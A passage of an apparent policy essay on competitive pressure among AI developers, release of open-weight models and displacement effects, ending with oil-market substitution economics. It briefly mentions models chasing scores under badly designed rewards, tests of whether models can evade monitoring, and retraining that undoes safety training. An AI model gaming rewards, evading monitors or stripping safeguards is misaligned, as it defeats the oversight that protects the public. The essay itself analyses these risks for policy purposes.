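Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival whose AI works. The cut costs the team something only if it would have won anyway, which happens 1/n of the time. Gains and costs balance at

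**s = µ ÷ (e × n)**, up to a maximum of 1.

The number of teams is in the denominator because a team with many rivals will probably lose, and a team that loses is not harmed by its own carelessness. The benefit of cutting corners stays the same, so the team cuts more corners.

If teams know their own capability, the weak ones take risks to make up for it. If they know everyone's, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, because a leader with a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. The model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 2:

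| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With the importance of ability (µ) set to 10 and enmity to 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. The risk in the model is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's ability, including their own, which surprised the model's creators.

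The percentages are only illustrative because nobody can measure µ or e for real companies. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, in which competitors can't make agreements and only the winner's precautions matter. Real developers release one AI model after another, and any developer can cause an accident. Newer work supports the result about the number of competitors better than the one about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two other models. In one, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. In the other, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms advance under a shared risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The results on information probably differ because news that a rival is close encourages a gamble in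 a single race, whereas firms that restrain each other for years need to be able to see whether the other is cheating.

### Whether there is anything to win

Some critics reject the premise that AI development is a race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that competition between the United States and China has no finish line, so a lead brings only temporary rewards. They add that AI knowledge leaks, and that a leader who speeds up also speeds up its competitors. OpenAI disclosed little about how its first reasoning model, o1, worked when it released the model in September 2024. But the release proved that the approach could succeed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson also suspect that talk of a race helps to create one, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more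 in response, much as belief in a race is self-fulfilling in the two-developer game.

*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly argues that although Thomas Edison and Henry Ford got rich, every developed country ended up with electricity and cars, and neither technology changed the balance of power. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. According to the post, AI is a race only if a system can improve itself so fast that a lead of months becomes unbeatable, and anyone who expects that should be especially worried about losing control of the system.

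In the game's terms, these critics argue that being the only one ahead is worth much less than people think. If they are right, the developers are not in a prisoner's dilemma, but they may still feel pressure to compete, because a company can keep losing customers even if nobody ever wins the race. The self-improvement scenario is also harder to dismiss than it was when the blog post appeared, before GPT-5. Axios reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026. Arbel and Tokson reply that chips, electricity and diminishing returns would still slow a self-improving system and let competitors catch up.

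### How a moving baseline ratchets

Armstrong and colleagues expected teams in a long race to lower their precautions a little at a time, each responding to the others. A company that measures risk against its competitors' models can lower its precautions this way without breaking its own rules. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the riskiest existing model, ten releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6. Five companies releasing two models a year each could do that in one year, with each company raising the risk only twice, by 10% each time.

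A fixed standard stops the process. If the limit were 1.5 times the original risk, the fourth release would pass at 1.46 times and the fifth would fail at 1.61. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, "pre-AI" and a moving one "post-AI".

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI with older safety-critical industries, most of which judge a system against set criteria and a stable baseline. It warns that when baselines shift, total risk could climb without anyone detecting it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls the same problem "risk creep" and points out that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everybody. Under the 10% rule, a single reckless release with twice the existing risk would immediately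 allow every careful company to release a system with 2.2 times the original risk.

The Forum also gives the case against fixed standards. They could handicap a developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards, and without common industry rules the developer may be unable to keep to them. Fixed standards also don't account for changes in the world unrelated to AI. If a company withheld a model under a 2023 standard, its customers would buy an equivalent from another company. In the two-developer game, this company is the one that holds back alone. It scores −10 instead of −9, and the catastrophe risk falls only from 12% to 10%. If such losses happen often enough, they could leave the least careful companies setting the pace, as Anthropic fears.

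This objection is about what a company should do, and a company can accept it while still measuring risk against a fixed baseline. A developer could report its model's risk relative to both the 2023 market and the current one, then explain why it was going ahead despite the 2023 figure. Outsiders would at least see the total risk rising. The Forum tentatively suggests another approach, in which developers promise to be at least as strict as the rest of the industry currently is and share enough information about their safeguards for others to check. That would stop any one company from being the worst, but the promise would weaken if the whole industry grew laxer. Somebody would have to set a common fixed standard, and the International AI Safety Report found that most risk management in the field is still voluntary.

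### Conditional promises and mutual limits

In an assurance game, the obvious remedy is for each developer to promise restraint if the others show it too. Such promises become less reliable as the number of rivals grows. Suppose a developer has ten rivals, any one of which could raise the risk to 10%, and each is 80% likely to hold back, independently of the others. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. That leaves an 89% chance that at least one proceeds, which is above the 83% at which the developer should proceed too. If only three of the ten are advanced enough to matter, the chance that at least one of them proceeds is 49%, and the developer should hold back. A pledge that depends on the few leading companies is therefore more likely to hold than one that depends on everybody.

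*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post in the newsletter Tech Trenches, argues more bluntly that Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, which applied only if every rival did the same, would never bind because at least one rival would always refuse. It also criticizes the company's later decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, because nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training start. The author believes there was some delay, since Anthropic had also disclosed one in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, but a rival deciding whether to hold back as well needs better evidence.

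Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a company can also change its rivals' behaviour by example. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi likes this effect but objects that Anthropic's fast progress also encourages its rivals to speed up.

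On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed industry-wide limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. They want evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would test whether people can still monitor what the models do.

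They suggested using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to define the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the company's own results on a logarithmic scale as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. Publishing such figures gives competitors useful information, which Pachocki considered acceptable for the sake of a shared measure. Each developer also begins to learn what the others are doing, as an assurance game requires.

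Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but he thought the measure had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It captures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. The figures he used, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, show how much that leaves out:

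| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (log-perplexity) | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. A company that had accepted a cap on pretraining could therefore still use the argument about rivals, saying it had to expand its reinforcement learning because everyone else would.

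Kaplan preferred a combination of measures. He suggested testing finished models' capabilities, testing directly whether they can evade monitoring, and tracking how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wanted outside auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one. Together these would be harder to game than a single number, but whoever checks them would need more access and have to use more judgment.

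### The antitrust suit

American competition law may stand in the way of any such agreement. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on 12 September. Amodei published an essay that day calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed.

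The plaintiffs object to companies slowing down together for safety's sake, but not to one company doing so by itself, as Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* explains. In the two-developer game, that would permit a company to hold back alone, which puts that company at a disadvantage, and forbid joint restraint, which works. The plaintiffs' suspicion is still reasonable, because members of a cartel also promise to hold back if the others do when they want to sell less and charge more. A judge can't tell a safety agreement from a cartel without deciding how dangerous the product is.

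Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman said that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. A law binding every developer would avoid the problem of a private agreement and would also cover companies that never volunteered. President Trump showed little interest and called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

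An American law or waiver would not bind Chinese developers, and the state newspaper China Daily complained that a safety framework without China was not really global. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American restraint could slow Chinese companies anyway, because they learn from American models and methods. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Limiting American companies' computing power would probably erase much of their lead, but not all of it. If American companies only delayed releasing finished models, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, and the gap might not shrink at all.

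## How copying changes the calculation

A power station can burn a tonne of coal only once, so when a mine closes, its customers need replacement coal every year, and other mines may supply only part of it. An AI model's weights, however, are a file that anybody can copy at almost no cost once one developer has released it. That file can supply everyone who wants it for as long as computers can run it.

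The effect of withholding a model depends more on when a rival releases an equally capable one than on whether a rival ever does. The rival's model replaces the withheld one completely, but only from its release date, when the displacement rate goes from 0 to 1.

Governments can delay the spread of some physical goods for decades. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* describes the costs of nuclear nonproliferation as enormous, but considers the policy at least somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that AI has no lasting equivalent. The most advanced models cost more to train each year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today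 can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner concludes that trying to keep a dangerous capability from terrorists indefinitely would become more invasive and less effective over time.

### The cost of going first

Suppose free access to some capability would cause 10 units of harm a year, and a rival will release it in nine months whatever happens. Those nine months are the lead time, the interval between one actor's release and when others would have made the capability available. A developer that releases it today adds 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 units of harm. After the rival's release date, the harm is the same either way. The displacement argument therefore reduces the harm the developer must justify from 10 units a year indefinitely to 7.5 units in total, but does not eliminate it.

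Defenders could also use the nine months to prepare. Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" and suggests, among other things, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and helping operators of critical infrastructure improve their security. Suppose this preparation would let defenders stop a fifth of the attacks in the two years after the rival's release, and that they couldn't do it while already under attack. Releasing early then causes another 0.2 × 10 × 2 = 4 units of harm, or 11.5 in total.

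But lead time doesn't reduce harm if nobody uses it to prepare. Suppose defenders do nothing until the attacks begin, and then need two years to stop them. The total harm is 20 units whether the attacks start today or in nine months, so holding back only postpones it. A developer that withholds a model and tells nobody what it can do may achieve little more than this delay. It achieves more if it lets defenders use the model first, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws.

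How much defenders can do in nine months depends on the field. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares several. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks and send the patch to users automatically, so publishing the flaw after a short delay usually helps defenders. In 2003, however, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Researchers have tried and failed to make vaccines against some viruses. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers were borrowing their disclosure habits from computer security, the field in which disclosure is easiest to justify.

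### Uncertain lead times and the value of waiting

Nobody knows the lead time in advance. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that a rival will match its model in three months, a 30% chance that it will take nine months, and a 10% chance that it will take five years. If early release causes 10 units of harm for each year of lead time, the most likely outcome is 2.5 units of harm. But the average lead time is 10.5 months, so the expected harm is 8.75 units, and more than half of that comes from the 10% chance of a five-year lead. A developer that plans around the most likely lead time will therefore underestimate the expected harm if long delays are possible. Short lead times also affect defences out of proportion to their length, because a defence that takes six months to build will not be ready in three.

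Past lags are only a rough guide to how long holding back a model would delay followers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that closed models made that April. In a later British and American test, the strongest open model, Kimi K3, fell far short of the leading American models (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Past lags may also understate the delay from holding back, since followers learn from the models they are trying to match.

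Uncertainty matters more because a developer can't undo an open release, though it can still open a closed model later. Suppose a developer thinks its model has an 80% chance of doing 5 units of net good and a 20% chance of doing 15 units of net harm. Releasing it now is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 15 = 1 unit on average. Now suppose six more months of testing would show which kind of model it is, but the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth. The developer would then release only a good model, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6 units on average.

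That advantage depends on the release being irreversible. If the developer could recall a bad model after six months, by which time it had done a tenth of its harm, releasing at once would be worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 3.7 units, slightly more than waiting. The displacement argument also weakens the case for waiting, because a rival may release something just as harmful in the meantime. But in this example, the developer would have to be about 87% sure that a rival would do so for releasing at once to be the better choice.

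Waiting can help even if the tests find nothing new, because the world may become better prepared, though it may also become more dangerous. Toner mentions that somebody may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. A developer can't count on the safeguards inside a released model to prevent this. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and researchers have recovered supposedly erased knowledge by retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing dangerous material from the training data gives longer-lasting protection, but someone can still supply the missing information when they use the model.

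### The late copy

The displacement argument is strongest once an equally capable model is public, because an attacker can already download that one. The company Thinking Machines relied on this reasoning when it released Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. It ran its own tests, had four outside organisations examine Inkling, and trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that even those versions remained comparable to existing open models on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber tasks. The company concluded that releasing the models was unlikely to add material risk.

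It also said that such a finding is "important but not sufficient". A model that is no more capable than its predecessors may still be easier to misuse, so the company considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make a difference. Price can matter too. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open one released about five months later. On cyber tasks that both solved every time, the closed model cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and the open one $0.28. For the same money, an attacker could make about 45 times as many attempts with the open one, so solving the same tasks doesn't make the two models equally harmful.

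Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore both the prospect that another group will soon publish the same result and the claim that earlier publications make their own only a small step. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". Shevlane and Dafoe did consider what attackers could discover for themselves, since no publication rule affects that.

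The argument for collective restraint is persuasive for future releases but less so for files that are already public. If every laboratory held back, the rival release that each of them predicts might not happen, but no rule adopted now can withdraw public files. A field could allow developers to release exact equivalents of public models without adding much risk. Equivalence would be hard to enforce, though, and a rule that tolerated slightly better copies would let risk rise gradually as each release became the baseline for the next.

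### Five developers and one mistake

A harmful release can be likely even if everyone involved means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered situations in which any member of a group can act alone and the result affects everybody. Suppose five developers have a model whose release would do more harm than good. Each judges the matter independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that release is safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases the model is 41%. For N developers who each have a probability p of making this mistake,

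**chance of release = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

With 20 developers, the chance of a release is 88%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic member of the group decides for everyone. They note that the problem is worse when nobody can undo the action. If the five developers each made a fresh decision once a year, the chance of a release within three years would be 79%.

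This gives some support to the prediction that "someone will", though perhaps not much. A developer deciding whether to release the model should count only the other four, and there is a 34% chance that at least one of them releases it by mistake. If the developer knows the model is harmful and releases it anyway because someone else would, it raises the chance of release from 34% to 100%. It would take 22 such rivals to make a mistaken release by at least one of them 90% likely.

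The same reasoning also gives a developer that believes the model is safe a reason to doubt its own judgement. Suppose the model was equally likely to be safe or harmful at the outset, and each developer judges correctly 90% of the time in either case. A developer that judges the model safe should put the chance that it is harmful at 10%. If it learns that one equally competent rival has judged the model harmful, the two opinions cancel out and the chance returns to 50%. A second opposing judgement raises it to 90%. So if a developer finds that it is the only one willing to release, it has probably made a mistake. (This doesn't follow if the others haven't considered the question, or have no such model to release.)

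Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways for a group to avoid the curse. Its members can share their evidence before deciding. If they can't communicate, each can demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one example, a person acting alone should go ahead if the estimated value is above zero, but with four possible actors the threshold should be one standard deviation higher. Members can also keep their own opinions and let the group decide what to do. If the five developers took a majority vote, a harmful release would require at least three of them to make the same mistake, and its chance would fall from 41% to 0.9%. Where a real vote is impractical or would risk an antitrust suit, each developer can consider how the vote would probably go.

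Scientists have deferred to a group before. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for continuing the research.

The obvious objection is that lone dissenters are sometimes right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong, and Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might have told him not to. They also concede that history may not favour the principle overall, but reply that people may remember successful rebels better than failures, and that earlier societies may have been too hostile to independent action for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse"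 Is Mostly Good* uses the concession against them. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse does not afflict every group, because members who understand the problem can allow for it.

AI developers differ from the model in two ways that affect the figures. They profit from releases, which probably makes them more likely to judge a release safe. They also use similar tests and read the same research, so their mistakes are not independent. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of release would be 10% instead of 41%, and their agreement that a system was safe would be no stronger evidence than one developer's opinion.

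### Hosted access can be withdrawn

Most of the leading models are hosted: the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can monitor use, ban customers, correct the model for everyone at once or switch it off. A developer that publishes the weights loses these options. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a dangerous model, which makes it harder for casual users to find. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a determined user can still get a copy from somebody who downloaded it earlier.

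A hosted service is in some ways more like a coal mine than a file, because the number of accidents grows with the number of people who use it. Suppose one conversation in ten million seriously harms the user, and a service handles 100 million conversations a day, so that it harms ten people a day. If the provider closes it and 80% of the conversations move to equally risky rivals, two fewer people are harmed each day. The displacement rate is 0.8, and the calculation works as it does for coal. Even if the rate were 1, the provider could fix the fault that caused the accidents, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do for everyone.

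A rival's hosted model doesn't make a capability public in the way a downloadable one does, because the host may detect and ban attackers. Suppose unrestricted access would cause 10 units of harm a year, and a hosted model's safeguards prevent 90% of it. If another developer then releases weights with the same abilities, the release adds up to 9 units a year. If the safeguards prevent only 20%, it adds at most 2. So a developer that cites a closed rival to justify releasing weights has to say how well the rival's safeguards work. The comparison also holds only if nobody steals the hosted model's weights, since thieves could remove the safeguards.

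Some options fall between keeping a model closed and releasing its weights. Thinking Machines describes hosted services that let customers retrain a model on their own data while the provider keeps the weights. Customers get many of the benefits of an open model, and the provider can still monitor them and revoke access. The company admits that this allows more misuse than ordinary hosted access, though less than releasing the weights.

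### The six-step method for open models

By early 2024 researchers were arguing about whether open models would help criminals and terrorists, often without saying what they were comparing the models with. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step method for estimating marginal risk, which has shaped the debate since. The paper applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left the analysis incomplete. Those six may still have been right, but on their own they had not established any added risk. The table summarises the two examples that the paper worked through.

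| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Altered sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat and the attacker | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have free automated tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping software |
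| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own searches | Platforms can remove images, but the software is widespread |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Vast numbers of images and documented harm to victims |
| Ease of defending against it | Defenders can use the models too, and know their own systems better | Models run on a phone, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible |
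| Uncertainty and assumptions | The balance between attack and defence will not shift dramatically | People will keep misusing models that are already public |

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from open models to be low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. Photoshop could already produce such images, but open models made the work much easier for people without skill, and users could adapt the models to depict a particular person. A new tool can therefore add risk even when an older one already does the same job. The low estimate for software flaws depended on an assumption that looks weaker now. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. That model was closed, but if open models match it within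 months, the 2024 estimate will be out of date. Kapoor and colleagues had expected the risk to change as models and defences improved.

They also caution that the method doesn't weigh the benefits of openness against the added risk, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It also doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of. Even so, Bengio and colleagues reported in January 2025 that broad agreement had emerged on judging the risks of openness by marginal risk.

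People who agreed on the principle could still disagree about the comparison. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that shared baselines are often difficult to establish, and recommends that developers describe the attacker they have in mind, including his skills, money and time, before they run any tests. A model that adds nothing to what a state weapons programme knows might still help an amateur. Shevlane and Dafoe had made the related point that the people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use its findings but not to discover them themselves.

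In 2026 Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which bases the level of scrutiny for a release on its marginal risk. Under the framework, an open model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. A model that equals them needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance, and a model well below them needs only lighter checks.

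The middle category is hard to reconcile with the difference between hosted and released models. An open model that matches the best closed ones may be the first model that capable that anyone can use without supervision. By the reasoning about lead time, it is a first release and should face the strictest examination. Concordia AI and Z.AI partly make up for this elsewhere by advising developers to set lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, and to test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of a model by retraining it. They also want developers to review periodically whether small increases in risk have added up.

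One framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Under it, developers can release the weights of a green model in full, should limit or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. Z.AI had already staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got hosted access, and the company published the weights only after it finished its safety evaluations. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, its developer can no longer suspend the release, and limiting the damage falls to hosting sites, companies that build on the model and the people defending against attacks.

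## How much of a refused project is replaced in commodity markets

When a government refuses to approve an oil field, the price of oil rises until other producers' extra output and buyers' reduced use together equal the missing oil. Other producers therefore normally replace only part of that oil, and consumption falls by the rest.

### The displacement formula

Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels of oil a day and a government keeps 1 million of them off the market. Other producers have a supply elasticity of 0.6, so they raise output by 0.6% when the price rises by 1%. Buyers have a demand elasticity of −0.4, so the same price rise leads them to use 0.4% less. A 1% price rise therefore closes the gap, because producers add about 0.6 million barrels and buyers give up 0.4 million. Other producers replace 60% of the withheld oil, and total consumption falls by the remaining 40%.

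In general, a loss of 1% of supply raises the price by 1 ÷ (supply elasticity + size of demand elasticity) percent, where "size" means ignoring the minus sign. Multiplying that by the supply elasticity gives the amount that others replace:

**displacement rate = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + size of demand elasticity)**

The share of a refused project's output that other producers replace depends only on the ratio of the supply elasticity to the demand elasticity. If these were 0.06 and 0.04, refusing a project that would have supplied 1% of the market would raise the price by 10%, but other producers would still replace 60% of the lost output.

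The size of the project doesn't matter either, though a company might argue that its field is too small to move the world price. As with Kagan's chickens, a small effect on each buyer can add up to a substantial total. In this example, a field producing 10,000 barrels a day would change the price by 0.01%, which no driver would notice. But consumption would change by 0.4 × 0.01% of 100 million barrels, which is 4,000 barrels a day, or 40% of the field's output.

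### The two conditions for perfect substitution

The formula gives a displacement rate of 1 only if buyers purchase the same amount whatever the price, or if other producers can supply unlimited extra amounts at the same price. In *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) consider both conditions implausible for oil. Drivers can travel less or switch to electric cars, and if supply expanded without limit at one price, shifts in demand would never change the price of oil.

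Dr Fisher's evidence about the Rocky Hill mine described a weaker version of each condition: coking coal has few substitutes (a low demand elasticity), and new mines abroad could supply it (a high supply elasticity). Elasticities of 3 for supply and −0.3 for demand would give a displacement rate of 91%, so refusing the mine would still reduce the amount of coal burned by 9% of the mine's output.

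The opposite extreme is a displacement rate of zero. In Harold Hotelling's 1931 economic model, owners of a fixed stock of oil eventually sell all of it, and the price affects only when they sell. If so, other producers may pump their oil sooner after a refusal, but not more in total. Prest and colleagues reject this as a guide to policy because the evidence for it is weak and cheaper energy could leave some oil in the ground permanently.

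### The Keystone XL dispute

In its 2014 review of Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline for oil from Canada's oil sands, the US State Department estimated that the project would add at most 27 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. Erickson and Lazarus (2014), in *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets*, put the maximum at 110 million. According to The Week's *Keystone XL pipeline could cause more greenhouse gas emissions than previously thought*, they attributed the whole difference to the pipeline's effect on world oil consumption, which the department had left out. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that other oil would fully replace the pipeline's oil if the project were refused (perfect substitution), and counting only how much dirtier oil sands are than other oil.

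Scientific American's *Keystone XL Would Increase Greenhouse Gas Pollution* reported on a model in which each extra barrel from the oil sands lowered the price enough to raise world consumption by 0.6 barrels. Other producers therefore cut back by 0.4 barrels, a displacement rate of 40%.

Lazarus and Erickson (2014) acknowledged deep uncertainty in a reply to a critic and gave a range of 0 to 110 million tonnes, depending on how much extra oil the pipeline would cause companies to extract. If trains or other pipelines would have carried all the oil anyway, Keystone XL would add nothing. If they would have carried half of it, each barrel in the pipeline would raise world consumption by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 barrels. Anyone assessing a pipeline or a port therefore has to estimate two displacement rates, which are the share of the oil that would otherwise have travelled by another route and the share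 of any extra oil that would replace oil produced elsewhere.

### An average over thirty estimates

Prest and colleagues collected estimates of long-run elasticities, which allow time for people to replace cars and for companies to drill wells. The 21 demand estimates ranged from −0.12 to −0.53 and averaged −0.33. The nine supply estimates ranged from 0.25 to 0.55 and averaged 0.42. These averages give a displacement rate of 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.33) = 56%. When the researchers drew 10,000 random pairs from the two lists, the displacement rate averaged 57%.

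Results for individual pairs of supply and demand estimates vary much more. The least responsive supply estimate combined with the most responsive demand estimate gives 32% replacement, and the opposite combination gives 82%. The researchers also discarded three demand estimates as implausible. With the average supply estimate, the least responsive of these (−0.04) would have given 91% and the most responsive (−1.21) 26%.

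They then added data on emissions from 586 oil and gas fields. An average barrel causes about 520 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent from extraction to final use. Keeping it off the market prevents about 220 kg after accounting for replacement, with a 95% range of 30 to 450 kg. A barrel from the oil sands causes about 650 kg. Keeping that barrel off the market prevents about 350 kg if the replacement is average oil, and 280 kg if it is other oil from the oil sands. Emissions fell in nearly 99% of the simulations.

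These figures make it unlikely that refusing oil increases emissions because the substitute is dirtier. At a displacement rate of 57%, total emissions would rise only if each substitute barrel caused more than about 1.75 times the emissions of a refused barrel. Oil from oil sands causes only 1.25 times the average.

### MarketSim

The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) leases the outer continental shelf (OCS), the seabed under American federal waters, to oil and gas companies. *Consumer Surplus and Energy Substitutes for OCS Oil and Gas Production* (2023) describes MarketSim, the model BOEM uses to estimate what would replace the companies' output without new leases. The model starts from a forecast of supply, demand and prices for oil, gas, coal and electricity. BOEM adds the production it expects from new leases, and for each year the model adjusts all four prices until supply equals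 demand in every market. BOEM uses the energy that the new production displaces as its estimate of what would replace that production without the leases.

MarketSim has separate elasticities for different producers and buyers, and it lets buyers switch fuels. It also spreads their responses to price changes over time, mostly according to how long equipment lasts. In the model, oil producers make 15% of their remaining adjustment each year. Drivers make about 9%, because the median American car is nearly 12 years old.

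The displacement rate depends on how long the market has had to adjust. For oil outside the United States, BOEM uses a supply elasticity of 0.28 and a demand elasticity of −0.15, which give a long-run rate of 65%. In the first year, producers make 15% of their long-run response and buyers make 9% of theirs, so the rate is 76%. A study of only the first year would therefore overstate long-run replacement.

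BOEM tested the model on 15 years of oil production from the Gulf of Mexico, about 186 million barrels. Without that oil, imports would make up 66% of the difference, American onshore oil 16%, and lower demand only 4.6%. Halving the elasticities of oil demand reduced the share from lower demand to 1.4%, and doubling them raised it to 9.1%. In a similar test for gas, lower demand made up 13%, with a range of 3% to 29%.

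In the oil result, Americans would replace about 95% of the lost oil, but BOEM's own elasticities for the rest of the world imply a worldwide displacement rate nearer 65%. The effect on the climate depends on the worldwide rate. MarketSim calculates imports as American consumption minus American production, so the remaining 4.6% appears to reflect only lower American consumption. Some of the extra imports would be oil that buyers in other countries gave up when the price rose. After a court ruling, BOEM examined whether MarketSim could help it estimate emissions abroad.

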